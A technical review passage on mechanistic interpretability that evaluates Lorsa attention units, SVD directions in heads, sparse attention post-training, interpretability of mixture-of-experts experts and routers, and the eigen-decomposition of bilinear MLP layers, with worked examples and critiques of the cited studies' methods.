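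The QK circuits are less simple, since they keep the full width of an original head. Groups of units share them to save parameters. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 units replace the 12 heads in a layer, and 64 are active per token. Each group of 64 units shares one QK circuit, so the layer has 96 different attention patterns. Such a group is almost an ordinary head whose 64 output dimensions can switch on and off separately.

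Some of the units are very specific. When Llama 3.1 8B processes "36+62=", three units fetch the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

He et al. compared Lorsa units with features of attention-output SAEs of the same size by having a language model describe each unit and predict its behaviour from the description. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, with 15 ties. Lorsa units therefore seem roughly as readable as SAE features, but the scores aren't a reason to prefer Lorsa.

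The team also counted how many of the original heads it takes to account for 90 percent of each unit. The team reports in the main text that about 25 percent of units are spread over several heads. In the appendix's more detailed breakdown, about half the units come from one head, a quarter from two, and a quarter from three or more, so the 25 percent figure seems to include only units that need at least three heads.

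This is still consistent with the lack of a confirmed example. One Lorsa unit that performs induction for the word "you" comes almost equally from two heads, but both are induction heads that make sense individually. For Luger and colleagues, a convincing case would be a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head but clear when several are viewed together.

A further test suggests that the original heads are fairly good units for determining where to attend. When the researchers fixed Lorsa's QK weights at those of the original heads, the FVU was 12.4 percent. Training those weights too reduced it only to 11.2 percent. The heads' main weakness as units may therefore be that each moves many things at once.

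QK circuits are also hard to simplify. Performance dropped sharply when the team made them narrower than the original heads' 64 dimensions, even when it kept the total number of parameters constant. Performance also dropped when there were fewer QK circuits than original heads. Jermyn and colleagues had similar trouble when they tried to reproduce attention patterns from feature pairs with one dimension on each side. About a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of what they could reproduce, and adding more didn't help. This may be because induction has to match any token with an earlier copy of itself, which one direction can't do.

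The one-dimensional outputs are also open to doubt. Attention-output SAEs, multi-token transcoders and Lorsa all write in one direction per unit:

| Unit | Where it attends | Training task |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-output SAE feature | Wherever the original heads attend | Reconstruct the output from itself |
| Multi-token transcoder feature | A mixture of the original heads' patterns | Predict the output from the input |
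| Lorsa unit | A new pattern, shared within a group | Predict the output from the input |

Luger and colleagues point out that this splits a behaviour like copying into many units. Lorsa, for example, has separate induction units for "ve", for last names and for abbreviations, even though one head could copy all of them by the same rule. Jermyn and colleagues looked for a natural number of output dimensions by grouping transcoder features with similar mixtures of heads. They found a smooth range from many small groups to a few large ones. If attention had two kinds of behaviour, narrow ones that move one thing and broad ones that copy everything, the groups should have come in two sizes. The data therefore don't favour any particular width.

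The OpenMOSS team, which developed Lorsa, now also uses it in attribution graphs. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* describes graphs for Qwen3-1.7B that contain both Lorsa units and transcoder features.

### Directions inside a head

Researchers can also split a head without training a replacement. Singular value decomposition divides each head's OV and QK matrices into rank-one pieces that add up to the original matrices. Unlike SAE features and Lorsa units, these pieces together match the network's parameters.

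Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, applied this to every attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small. They gave each singular direction a weight between 0 and 1, then adjusted the weights to preserve the model's predictions on a task while using as few directions as possible. A weight below 1 replaced part of the signal in that direction with the signal from a version of the prompt that had a different answer.

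On the sentences about John and Mary, the reduced model kept about 9 percent of the directions and had a KL divergence of 0.21 from the full model. Accuracy fell from 79 to 70 percent. On a task that requires a number larger than an earlier one, the reduced model kept about 5 percent of the directions but gave the same answer as the full model only a third of the time. So the claim that pruning has minimal impact is fair for some tasks but not for the number task.

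In a head known for copying names, one direction gave high values to names and low values to action words such as "went". Another responded to names, more strongly at their first mention, and a third responded almost only to the first token of the text. This suggests that a head can combine several simple functions, but the descriptions come from a narrow set of sentences. Ahmad and colleagues also acknowledge that they haven't established what each direction causes. Singular directions can mix overlapping features, as with QK matrices. Because the decomposition treats each head separately, it can't find a behaviour that spans several heads, which parameter decomposition can do in principle.

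### Paths through many heads

To use any of these units in an attribution graph, researchers also need to know which heads carry the influence of one feature on another. Freezing the attention patterns makes the total influence easy to compute, but that total combines every route through the heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a signal can pass through one of the heads in each layer or skip the layer. There are therefore 13 routes through one layer and 13⁵, or 371,293, through five, without counting the different token positions along the way. Cross-layer transcoders don't help, because their features can still be many layers apart.

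Kamath and colleagues solve this by putting features between every two layers, so that no edge passes through more than one head in succession. The contribution of each head to an edge, its *head loading*, is then a single term:

a_s · a_t · (v_tᵀ W_OV^h v_s) · A^h_ts

Here a_s and a_t are the activations of the source and target features, v_s and v_t are their directions, and A^h_ts is the head's attention weight. If the activations are 2 and 3, a head with a weight connection of 0.2 and an attention weight of 0.9 contributes 1.08. A head with a stronger connection of 0.5 but an attention weight of 0.1 contributes 0.3.

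The team considered three kinds of features: multi-token transcoders, attention-output SAEs added to graphs with ordinary transcoders, and SAEs on the residual stream. The first two are closer to what attention does, but the team chose the third because it produced less error. With the other two, error nodes came to dominate the attributions. The residual stream is a running sum, so approximating each layer's output separately makes the errors add up. After ten blocks, the description of the stream contains the errors of ten attention layers and ten MLPs. An SAE on the stream describes the whole vector afresh at each layer, so only its own error matters.

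The graphs became better at explaining attention but lost the main advantage of transcoders. Without transcoders, the strength of a connection through an MLP again depends on the rest of the input, so an edge may be hard to interpret or specific to one prompt.

### Retraining the model to use less attention

*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (Draye, Lei and colleagues, 2025) changes the model so that its heads are easier to study, whereas the methods above all try to find better units in a model as it is. It adds a gate to every connection between two tokens. The gate is open with probability sigmoid(q_i · k_j), and a closed gate sets the attention weight to exactly zero. Training then minimises the expected number of open gates while holding the prediction loss at a chosen target. The pressure to close gates increases when the loss is below the target and eases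 when it is above.

The target loss was 3.50 for GPT-2, up from an original 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo-7B, up from 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their targets. Their loss therefore rose slightly, but GPT-2 used only 0.22 percent of its possible attention connections and OLMo only 0.44 percent. At most positions, a typical GPT-2 head now attends to nothing.

Sparsity made circuits smaller. Explaining 90 percent of GPT-2's behaviour when copying a string of letters took 61 heads in the original model and 9 in the sparse one. On the other tasks the reduction in heads was sometimes much smaller, as little as 1.4-fold.

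They also trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and measured which heads carry each edge in ten attribution graphs. On average, the sparse model used 16.1 times fewer key-query pairs and 3.4 times fewer heads to reach 90 percent of the attribution. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model carried 80 percent of the influence from "large" to "small", compared with more than forty in the original. Computing a graph's head attributions took minutes instead of hours, because closed connections contribute exactly zero.

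The gap between 16.1 and 3.4 suggests that most of the gain comes from each head attending to fewer tokens, and less of it from needing fewer heads. A head that attends rarely can still have several unrelated roles, so retraining doesn't necessarily make it a better unit. The attribution results come only from GPT-2, trained on passages of 64 tokens, because training cross-layer transcoders for OLMo would have taken too much compute. Retraining also adjusted all of GPT-2's weights, so a circuit found in the sparse version may differ from the one the original model uses, even where the two give the same answer.

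## Experts and routers in mixture-of-experts models

Researchers had to retrain GPT-2 and OLMo-7B to make their attention sparse. A mixture-of-experts model is sparse from the start, because its routers run only a few of its small MLPs, called experts, on each token. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that most leading open models now have this design.

It suggests three kinds of unit:

- a whole expert
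- a single neuron inside an expert
- a feature that the router reads when it chooses experts

Experts and their neurons are parts of the network, so they match its location, function and parameters without extra training, but researchers need to test whether people can understand them. Features are directions learned from activations, and whether they suit the router depends on how it reads the residual stream.

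### Neurons inside experts

Herbst and colleagues favour the whole expert as the unit of interpretation, but they start with neurons. They used *k-sparse probing*, which picks the k neurons whose average activation differs most between tokens with and without some property, and trains a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If a classifier trained on one neuron does as well as one trained on 64, the property probably has a dedicated neuron.

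They tested six dense models and six mixture-of-experts models on 58 properties, most of them grammatical or typographical, such as being an adjective, a LaTeX subscript or part of an import statement. The score was F1, which combines precision P (the share of predicted cases that are real) and recall R (the share of real cases found):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In mixture-of-experts models, a single neuron often scored close to 1. Dense models scored lower, and the gap was widest at k = 1. OLMoE-1B-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters but uses only 1 billion on each token, scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, so a larger total size doesn't explain the advantage. Models that run a smaller share of their experts scored higher still.

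The study's design favours the mixture-of-experts models in two ways. First, their best probe is chosen from more candidates. For each property, the team trained a probe on every layer of a dense model, but on every expert in every layer of a mixture-of-experts model, then kept the best probe.

| Model | Experts run per token | Probes to choose from |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | (dense) | 32 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 |
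| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.25% | 6,144 |

In these models, the number of attempts rises as routing becomes sparser, which could produce some of the same trend. The probes also have less data in sparser models. The team collected 5,000 tokens per property and gave each expert's probe only those routed to that expert. An average expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B would receive about 310, with about 80 left for testing after training. With thousands of probes tested on so few tokens, some will do well by chance.

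Scoring a neuron only on the tokens routed to its expert can also inflate its score. Suppose the router sends an expert 300 tokens from the sample, and 270 of them are adjectives. A classifier that always answers "adjective" then has a precision of 0.9, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.95. On the balanced sample given to a dense model, the same classifier would have an F1 of 0.67. Unless someone rebalances the tokens after routing, a high score may reflect the router's selection of tokens more than the neuron's own selectivity. Herbst and colleagues acknowledge that the router has already acted as a coarse filter. It would be fairer to score each neuron on all 5,000 tokens and count it as inactive wherever its expert doesn't run.

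A polysemantic neuron can also pass this test, for example by responding to every adjective and occasionally to something quite different. The results make it plausible that experts contain cleaner detectors for common properties than dense MLPs do, but they can't establish the paper's claim that experts approach monosemanticity.

### Labels for whole experts

If an expert has fairly clean neurons and receives only certain tokens, it may do one describable job. To test this, the team measured an expert's contribution to the residual stream at each token by multiplying the length of its output vector by its routing weight. They gave a language model the 20 passages with the largest contributions, along with the tokens the expert promoted there, and the model wrote a one-sentence label. A second model used the label to separate ten passages where the expert was highly active from ten where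 other experts were.

The team labelled hundreds of experts in three models this way, and most of the labels scored above 0.8, compared with 0.67 for always answering "yes". One expert in the last layer of OLMoE closes brackets in LaTeX, and a late expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform narrow tasks rather than covering broad subjects such as biology.

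They support this with a measurement that needs no labels. They grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters of similar tokens and measured how much the tokens each expert promotes differ from the layer's average. In late layers, the difference was much larger with 5,000 clusters than with 10. But using more clusters generally increases this kind of measurement whatever the experts do, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems that the experts have narrow tasks.

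The team also tested whether the labels predict an expert's effect on the output. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they generated sentences in which the expert, according to its label, should promote a particular word, such as "room" after "the elephant in the". The expert usually ranked among the eight largest contributors to that word in its layer. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80 percent of the time.

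OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts on each token, so an expert the router selects is almost certain to be in the top eight. The router would leave out a randomly chosen expert 87.5 percent of the time. The test therefore shows that the labels predict routing much better than chance. It is weaker evidence about causes, because the team calculated each expert's contribution without removing any experts to see what changed.

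### Important neurons outside the specialised experts

An expert is a good unit only if its neurons belong together. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, looked at how the neurons that matter for a domain are distributed over experts. They score neuron j by the size of what it adds to the residual stream over a set of texts:

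importance_j = ‖w_j‖ · √( Σ_t (g(t) h_j(t))² )

Here h_j(t) is the neuron's activation at token t, g(t) is its expert's routing weight, and w_j is the neuron's column of the down-projection. A neuron gets no credit at tokens where its expert doesn't run.

The team studied six models on nine groups of texts, covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code, most of them in both free-text and multiple-choice form. For each group, they selected the most important neurons in each layer. The selected neurons depended on the domain. When the team selected the top 6.25 percent, two samples from the same group shared 58 to 74 percent of their selected neurons, while samples from different groups shared 15 to 24 percent.

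They also cluster in certain experts, though far from completely. The ranges below cover the six models:

| Share of a domain's selected neurons | Top 1% selected | Top 12.5% selected |
|---|---|---|
| In the tenth of experts with the most | 53–84% | 36–62% |
| In the other nine tenths | 16–47% | 38–64% |

Someone who studied only the experts most involved in medicine would therefore miss a substantial part of what the model uses for medical text.

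Knowing which experts are involved is not enough either, because a domain uses particular neurons within an expert, and other domains use other neurons in the same expert. The overlap between two samples from the same domain was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than it would be if the same number of neurons had been picked at random from each expert.

The way domain-specific neurons are spread across experts helps to explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether experts specialise. Zhou and colleagues call an expert enriched for a domain if it holds more than its share of the neurons that matter only to that domain. For a typical domain, 13 to 23 percent of experts were enriched, and they held 66 to 83 percent of these neurons. They also received a larger share of the tokens from that domain than from others, by 4 percentage points in one model and 14 to 26 in the rest. But they contained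 neurons for other domains too, so their routing may not look specialised.

The importance score includes routing weights, so some link between important neurons and routing is inevitable. To check this, the team divided each neuron's score by the number of tokens its expert received. The link weakened but persisted, and median correlations fell from 0.37–0.67 to 0.16–0.38.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that models organise domain specialisation at the level of neurons, not whole experts. They and Herbst and colleagues both reject the idea of one expert per subject, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. An expert that closes brackets, for example, would matter for both mathematics and code, so it would look mixed in a study of domains. The stronger evidence against the expert as a unit is that different texts rely on different neurons within it. However, a neuron can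 be important without being interpretable, and Zhou and colleagues didn't test whether anyone can describe these neurons.

An expert can also change internally while its overall role looks stable. The ranking of experts by importance had a median correlation of 0.99 between neighbouring checkpoints of OLMoE's pretraining, compared with 0.94 for the ranking of neurons. The correlation for neurons was only 0.34 between the first checkpoint and the last. Both rankings changed very little after pretraining, so a label assigned then is more likely to stay accurate than one assigned during pretraining.

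Pruning offers a practical way to compare neurons and experts as units, since people should be able to remove a good unit without damaging much else. With 75 percent of GLM-4.7-Flash kept, removing neurons across experts gave an average benchmark score of 71.9, and a published method that removes whole experts gave 69.0. The full model scored 74.7. With half of Qwen3-30B-A3B kept, removing experts did better, scoring 60.8 compared with at best 52.7 for removing neurons. The full model scored 78.5. The team had both results for only these two models, and the results don't settle which unit is better.

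### A linear router and the features it reads

An expert's neurons can't explain why the router chose that expert. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, start from the router's form. A standard router has one vector w_i for each expert and gives the expert the score

s_i = w_i · x

It then runs the k experts with the highest scores. Because the score is linear in x, information that only a nonlinear function could extract has no effect on the choice. This suits a sparse autoencoder, which also describes x as a weighted sum of directions. Writing z_f for the activation of feature f and d_f for its direction, the score becomes

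s_i ≈ w_i · b + Σ_f z_f (w_i · d_f)

Each feature adds its activation times a fixed number to a router's score, and no feature changes the effect of another. In an attention score, however, features contribute in pairs. Generic directions can therefore match the functional form of a router's operation, even though their training doesn't take that operation into account.

Lasy and colleagues conjecture that each router vector is a linear combination of feature directions. Linear combinations of 32,768 directions can normally produce any vector in a 2,048-dimensional space, so the conjecture is only interesting if a few readable features account for most of each routing choice.

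The router selects only the k experts with the highest scores, so a high score doesn't guarantee selection. The method therefore looks at an expert's lead, which is its score minus the score of the expert it must exceed to be selected. Suppose the feature "injury" has activation 4 and "plural noun" has activation 2. Their dot products with expert A's router vector are 0.5 and 0.1, and with expert B's they are 0.1 and 0.6. A's score is 2.2 and B's is 1.6, so A leads by 0.6. "Injury" adds 4 × (0.5 − 0.1) = 1.6 to this lead, and "plural noun" subtracts 1.0. A feature that raises both scores equally doesn't change the lead.

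In the experiments, however, the SAEs describe the residual stream before the block's attention layer, while the router reads it afterwards. The features therefore miss whatever attention adds, so the sum is only approximate.

To see how well features predict routing, the team trained a linear classifier for each expert on SAE feature activations. They compared these classifiers with ones that use the same number of active values from the residual stream's raw coordinates or principal components (the directions in which it varies most), and with simple statistics about which tokens go to which expert. The table gives the average F1 over experts for one layer of each model.

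| Predictor | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| Principal components | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Raw coordinates | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Current and previous token | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Current token | 0.56 | 0.30 |

The comparison needs the limit on active values because, without it, a linear function of the raw coordinates could express anything a linear function of the features can. The result supports SAE features as a compact description of what the router uses. In gpt-oss-20b, they did better than the alternatives at four of the five layers tested. At the fifth, their F1 was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for raw coordinates, and the SAE for that layer also had the largest reconstruction error.

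### One expert, several unrelated jobs

The features that predict an expert's selection often have little in common. One expert in gpt-oss-20b responds to words for injuries such as "bruised", to code and legal citations, to the ends of brand names, and to electronic components. Lasy and colleagues call this *superposed specialisation*, by analogy with features that share neurons. Unrelated topics rarely occur together, so they can share an expert with little interference.

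Researchers tested whether each expert has a single subject by sorting features into about 50 clusters of similar meaning and counting how many clusters each expert's 20 most predictive features fell into. The count would be 1 if every expert had a single subject and about 17 if the features were random. The averages were 10.8 in OLMoE and 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b, so experts are more coherent than chance but far from having a single subject. The count may be somewhat too high because the method assigns each feature to only one expert. If several experts share a subject, the method divides that subject's features among them and fills the remaining places with less related ones.

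RouterInterp turns the features into written descriptions. For each expert, a language model sees examples of 45 features, including cases where the feature is active and the router chooses the expert and cases where it doesn't. Another model then uses the description to predict whether the router selects the expert on new passages, of which 15 percent are positive. The team ran the labelling method of Herbst and colleagues through the same test:

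| Source of the description | OLMoE-1B-7B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.31 | 0.38 |
| List of an expert's most frequent tokens | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

The score for OLMoE's expert labels fell from above 0.8 to 0.31 for several reasons. Positive cases are rarer in the new test, and its scorer is stricter. The original test also took its positive passages from those where the expert contributed most, while the new one includes ordinary cases. The labels for 19 percent of OLMoE's experts were so narrow that they scored zero. Expert labels thus seem to share a weakness of neuron descriptions, which fit the strongest activations much better than the rest.

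The comparison isn't entirely even, because RouterInterp aims to explain when the router chooses an expert and the other method what the expert contributes. RouterInterp's descriptions are also far from complete. In one version for gpt-oss-20b, the router had selected the expert in fewer than half of the passages that matched the expert's description.

### When routing weights are informative

A routing weight is an explicit number that anyone can read while the model runs, so it may be treated as a measure of importance. *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?* (Javadov, 2026) tested a similar interpretation in Block Attention Residuals, an architecture that routes over depth rather than over experts. A normal transformer adds every layer's output to the residual stream with equal weight. In Block Attention Residuals, each attention layer and MLP instead receives a mixture of earlier states,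 weighted by a softmax.

Javadov compared two 0.6-billion-parameter models. One had learned its routing during training. The other was an ordinary transformer loaded into the new architecture with a fixed rule that gives most of the weight to the current state. Both models produce routing weights, but the second model's weights follow from the rule and don't depend on the text.

The task was to look up a value in a short list. Javadov removed one source at a time from the mixture, rescaled the other weights to sum to one, and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. In the ordinary model, only removing the current state had a clear effect. In the trained model, removing the token embeddings (the vectors the model starts from) lowered the log-probability by 7.25, removing the current state by 4.17, and removing older blocks by 1.80.

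The fixed weights unsurprisingly provided no information about the model, since Javadov chose the rule. The results for the trained model are more useful as a warning that a source's weight may not match the effect of removing it. In the inputs to the model's MLPs, the current state had 60 percent of the weight, but removing it there worsened performance by only 1.25. The embeddings had 23 percent, and removing them worsened performance by 6.38. Another source had about 9 percent, and removing it had no detectable effect.

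Routers over experts are always trained, so they avoid the first problem but not necessarily the second. The evidence covers one trained model and an artificial task, and Javadov didn't test experts. Still, this evidence is a good reason to check an expert's importance by removing the expert, rather than infer it from how often or how strongly the router selects that expert.

### Transcoders for mixture-of-experts layers

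Learned features are harder to apply inside the experts than at the router. Shabalin and Piotrowski recommend that a transcoder have at least four times as many features as the layer has neurons, and say that in practice this rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. Each layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has 256 routed experts with 512 neurons each, plus a *shared expert* of the same size that runs on every token. A transcoder for these 131,584 neurons would need more than 526,000 features. A typical transcoder has 262,144, slightly fewer than the 263,168 needed to copy each neuron once for positive and once for negative activations.

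In transcoders of this kind trained on one layer, close copies of neurons made up 15.8 percent of the features and covered 25.6 percent of the layer's neurons. When the features were initialized from neuron directions, these figures rose to 30.7 and 44.0 percent. On this evidence, the transcoder is an incomplete copy of the layer's neurons, which are already available as units.

This is a sensible warning, but it comes from one layer of one model and rests on the assumption that features unlike any neuron add little. The clearest counterexample in dense models was the test with common two-word phrases, where the match rate in Gemma 3 4B was 75.6 percent for the transcoder and zero for neurons. Routed neurons in the mixture-of-experts model Gemma 4 26B-A4B narrowed that gap, reaching 20.1 percent. Some of the improvement may come from having more neurons to choose from, since each layer of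 Gemma 4 has about 90,000 routed neurons, compared with 10,240 neurons per layer in Gemma 3 4B. The test didn't include a transcoder for Gemma 4, so it can't show whether one would still do better.

Routed experts may also be a smaller part of the computation than their number suggests. Shabalin and Piotrowski built attribution graphs from Gemma 4's neurons for 23 short prompts. One routed expert typically had more than half of the routed experts' total influence in a layer, but in most layers the shared expert had more influence than all the routed experts combined. They caution that this could reflect a flaw in how attribution graphs measure influence.

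If the measurement is right, labels for routed experts leave out much of what these layers do. The shared expert receives every token, so routing does not narrow its inputs, and shared-expert neurons in two other models appeared largely polysemantic. Gemma 4's shared expert is small, with 2,112 neurons per layer, so a transcoder for it alone would need only about 8,400 features to meet the fourfold rule.

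## Bilinear layers and other networks designed to be decomposed

Transcoders and similar tools look for good units after a network has been trained. Some researchers instead build the network from operations they already know how to take apart. The Sparse Transformer, with its eight active neurons per MLP, is one such network. The cleanest mathematics belongs to the *bilinear layer*, which is a gated MLP without the Swish function:

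m = W_down ((W_gate x) ⊙ (W_up x))

*A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (Sharkey, 2023) proposes the bilinear layer as easier to study than a standard MLP. In a ReLU layer, the way input features combine depends on which neurons are active, and finding that out generally requires running the layer. A bilinear layer multiplies two linear functions of the input, W_up x and W_gate x. Each pair of input features therefore has a fixed effect on each output, which researchers can calculate from the weights.

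### One matrix for each output

Choose any direction d in the layer's output, for instance one that raises the score of "are". Let p_k and q_k be the two input vectors of neuron k (its rows in W_gate and W_up), and let c_k be the dot product of d with the neuron's output vector. The output along d is

d · m = Σ_k c_k (p_k · x)(q_k · x) = xᵀ Q x

Q = ½ Σ_k c_k (p_k q_kᵀ + q_k p_kᵀ)

Q is the *interaction matrix* for d. The product p_k q_kᵀ is usually not symmetric, but its entries at (i, j) and (j, i) both multiply x_i x_j, so replacing each of them with their average changes nothing. This makes Q symmetric, which means it has real eigenvalues λ_i and perpendicular eigenvectors v_i of length one. The output becomes

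xᵀ Q x = Σ_i λ_i (v_i · x)²

Each eigenvector is a unit that projects the input onto one direction, squares the result and adds it to the output with weight λ_i. The units don't interact, and their sum equals the output exactly for every input. Finding them takes no training data. In a model with a 512-dimensional residual stream and 2,048 neurons per layer, at most 512 units describe any one output.

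An attention score is bilinear too, but it has a different token's vector on each side and therefore needs pairs of singular vectors.

These eigenvectors come from the layer's parameters and match its input-output function exactly, but they are not its neurons. Different sets of neurons can produce the same Q, so we can't tell from the eigenvectors which set the layer has.

### Multiplying two numbers

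Suppose a layer has one neuron, which computes x₁ · x₂. Its input vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so Q has zeros on its diagonal and ½ in the other two places. Multiplying Q by (1, 1) gives (½, ½), which is half the original vector. Multiplying Q by (1, −1) gives (−½, ½), which is minus half the original. The eigenvalues are therefore ½ and −½. After scaling both eigenvectors to length one, we get

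x₁x₂ = ½ ((x₁ + x₂)/√2)² − ½ ((x₁ − x₂)/√2)²

Some numbers confirm this:

| x₁, x₂ | Unit along (1, 1) | Unit along (1, −1) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2 | 6.25 | −0.25 | 6 |
| 3, −2 | 0.25 | −6.25 | −6 |
| 3, 0 | 2.25 | −2.25 | 0 |

In the last row, only one of the two inputs is present and the units cancel. A bilinear layer can use this cancellation to detect when two things are true at once.

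A drawback of squaring is that a unit gives the same output for v and −v. A layer can still compute linear functions if it has constant offsets, which are equivalent to adding a coordinate that is always 1 to the input.

### Digits and clothes

Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) tried this on real tasks in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*. They first trained small networks with a single bilinear layer to classify handwritten digits and pictures of clothes. Each class has its own output direction and so its own interaction matrix.

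For each digit, only a few of the 512 eigenvalues were large, and keeping only a handful of eigenvectors lowered accuracy by about 0.01 percent. The eigenvectors can be viewed as images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive ones detect the horizontal stroke at the top in slightly different positions, and the next two detect the bottom part. Some negative ones respond to strokes that a 5 doesn't have. The strongest eigenvectors from separately trained networks had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, so the networks had learned much the same patterns.

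The images were this clear only when the team added noise to the training data. Without it, some eigenvectors concentrated on stray pixels near the edge, a sign of overfitting. The team took a network trained without noise and, without running it, used its eigenvectors to build a pattern for the edge of the image. This pattern caused more misreadings than random patterns did, which is good evidence that the eigenvectors affect the network's answers.

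In another test, a network had to learn a rule from a public interpretability challenge, under which an image is "true" if it resembles a particular picture of a 1 or the negative of that picture. The interaction matrix had one large eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector showed the picture. The rule suits the method very well, since a squared unit responds equally to a pattern and its negative. The method also doesn't work on the challenge's original network, so Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear one.

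### Language models

Nobody knows in advance which output directions to choose in the middle of a language model, so Pearce and colleagues took theirs from SAEs trained on the MLP's output. This means the method still depends on training data. They studied three bilinear transformers with 33, 162 and 335 million parameters.

When each SAE feature's activation was estimated from its strongest eigenvector alone, the estimate's correlation with the true activation averaged about 0.65. With the two strongest eigenvectors, the correlation was above 0.75 for most features. These figures cover only tokens where the feature is active, and correlations were generally lower on other tokens. A correlation of 0.75 corresponds to only 56 percent of the variance, so two eigenvectors capture the main trend for a typical feature but leave out much of the detail.

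The result also depended heavily on how long the SAE was trained. Training 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, but lowered the reconstruction error only from 0.17 to 0.15. Two SAEs can therefore reconstruct the layer's output about equally well even though the features of one are much simpler to compute from the layer's input.

One feature in the smallest model works much like the product of x₁ and x₂. It activates on words such as "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". Its interaction matrix has strong entries between features for negation and features that promote negative words, but hardly any between a feature and itself. The two largest eigenvalues are 0.62 and −0.66, almost equal and opposite, as in the worked example. A sentiment feature alone activates both eigenvectors about equally, so their contributions cancel. When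 a negation is also present, the positive eigenvector dominates. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge that they cherry-picked this circuit, and even here the two eigenvectors had a correlation of only 0.66 with the feature's activation.

### Exact units can still be the wrong ones

Like the singular vectors of a QK matrix, eigenvectors have to be perpendicular and can mix features of equal strength. Suppose a layer computes

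x₁x₂ + x₃x₄

The eigenvalue ½ now occurs twice. One valid pair of eigenvectors is (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), which keeps the two products separate. Another is (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, 1, −1, −1), which mixes them. Both pairs give the correct output for every input, so we can't use exactness to choose between them.

Ranking eigenvectors by eigenvalue can mislead too, because a large eigenvalue has no effect if the layer's inputs never point in that direction.

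Pearce and colleagues accept that eigenvectors may be polysemantic and suggest looking for sparse, overlapping directions in the weights instead. This would bring back some of the choices that any dictionary method requires. A bilinear layer removes the approximation error, but researchers still have to decide which of several exact descriptions is the most useful.

### The cost of removing the nonlinearity

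A design like this is more attractive if it loses little performance. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer language models of about 30 million parameters, each with one of three kinds of MLP: bilinear, gated with a ReLU (ReGLU), or gated with a Swish (SwiGLU).

| Prediction loss | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

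The SwiGLU model reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6 percent less data. The bilinear layer is slightly faster to compute, so the difference almost disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time.

In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) repeated the comparison with models of about 500 million parameters and found almost no difference between bilinear and SwiGLU layers. Riggs also replaced the softmax in attention with the product of two attention patterns, which makes attention a polynomial as well. The model with both changes needed about 4 percent more data to reach the same loss. This figure is quite uncertain, and Riggs's estimate for the new attention ranges from 15 percent worse to 10 percent better. The new attention also had about 10 percent more parameters, and the bilinear variants did much worse in smaller models, perhaps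 because Riggs had started from code tuned for softmax attention at that size.

The cost therefore looks small up to half a billion parameters. Nobody has published a comparable test at the scale of leading models.

### Why ordinary gated layers don't decompose this way

Most current language models use SwiGLU, which differs from a bilinear layer only in its Swish function. With g and u for a neuron's two readings, its activation is

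Swish(g) · u = sigmoid(g) · g · u

This is the bilinear product multiplied by sigmoid(g), which is 0.95 when g is 3, 0.5 when g is 0 and 0.05 when g is −3. Each neuron's contribution to Q includes this factor, so the interaction matrix changes with the input. The matrix still gives the exact output for one input, but a researcher can't compute it once from the weights and use it for every input. Connections between SAE features through an MLP have the same problem.

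Breslow (2026) points out in *Gated MLPs as Symmetry-Broken Rank-1 Bilinear Attention* that applying Swish to one of the two readings also stops them from being interchangeable. A bilinear neuron with readings 3 and −1 has an activation of −3 in either order. With Swish, the activation is about −2.9 if Swish is applied to the 3 and about −0.8 if it is applied to the −1.

The approximation is good only where the gate reading is large and positive, so the effective encoders that Shabalin and Piotrowski use describe a neuron only when it is strongly active. These encoders are closely related to eigenvectors. If a bilinear neuron's two input vectors have the same length, the eigenvectors of its interaction matrix point along the sum and difference of those vectors, as (1, 1) and (1, −1) do in the worked example.

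It may be possible to convert an existing model to use bilinear layers. Swish has a version with an adjustable parameter, z · sigmoid(βz), which becomes the linear function z/2 when β is zero. Pearce and colleagues gradually lowered β to zero in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, and then continued training. After 400 million tokens in total, its loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy trained on the same data with β unchanged, and the gap was still shrinking. This takes little compute compared with training a new model, but the converted model may not compute its answers in the same way as the original.

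### What happens when layers are stacked

The eigenvectors of a bilinear layer exactly describe its output in terms of its own input, however deep the layer is in a network. But in a deep network, that input is the result of many earlier computations.

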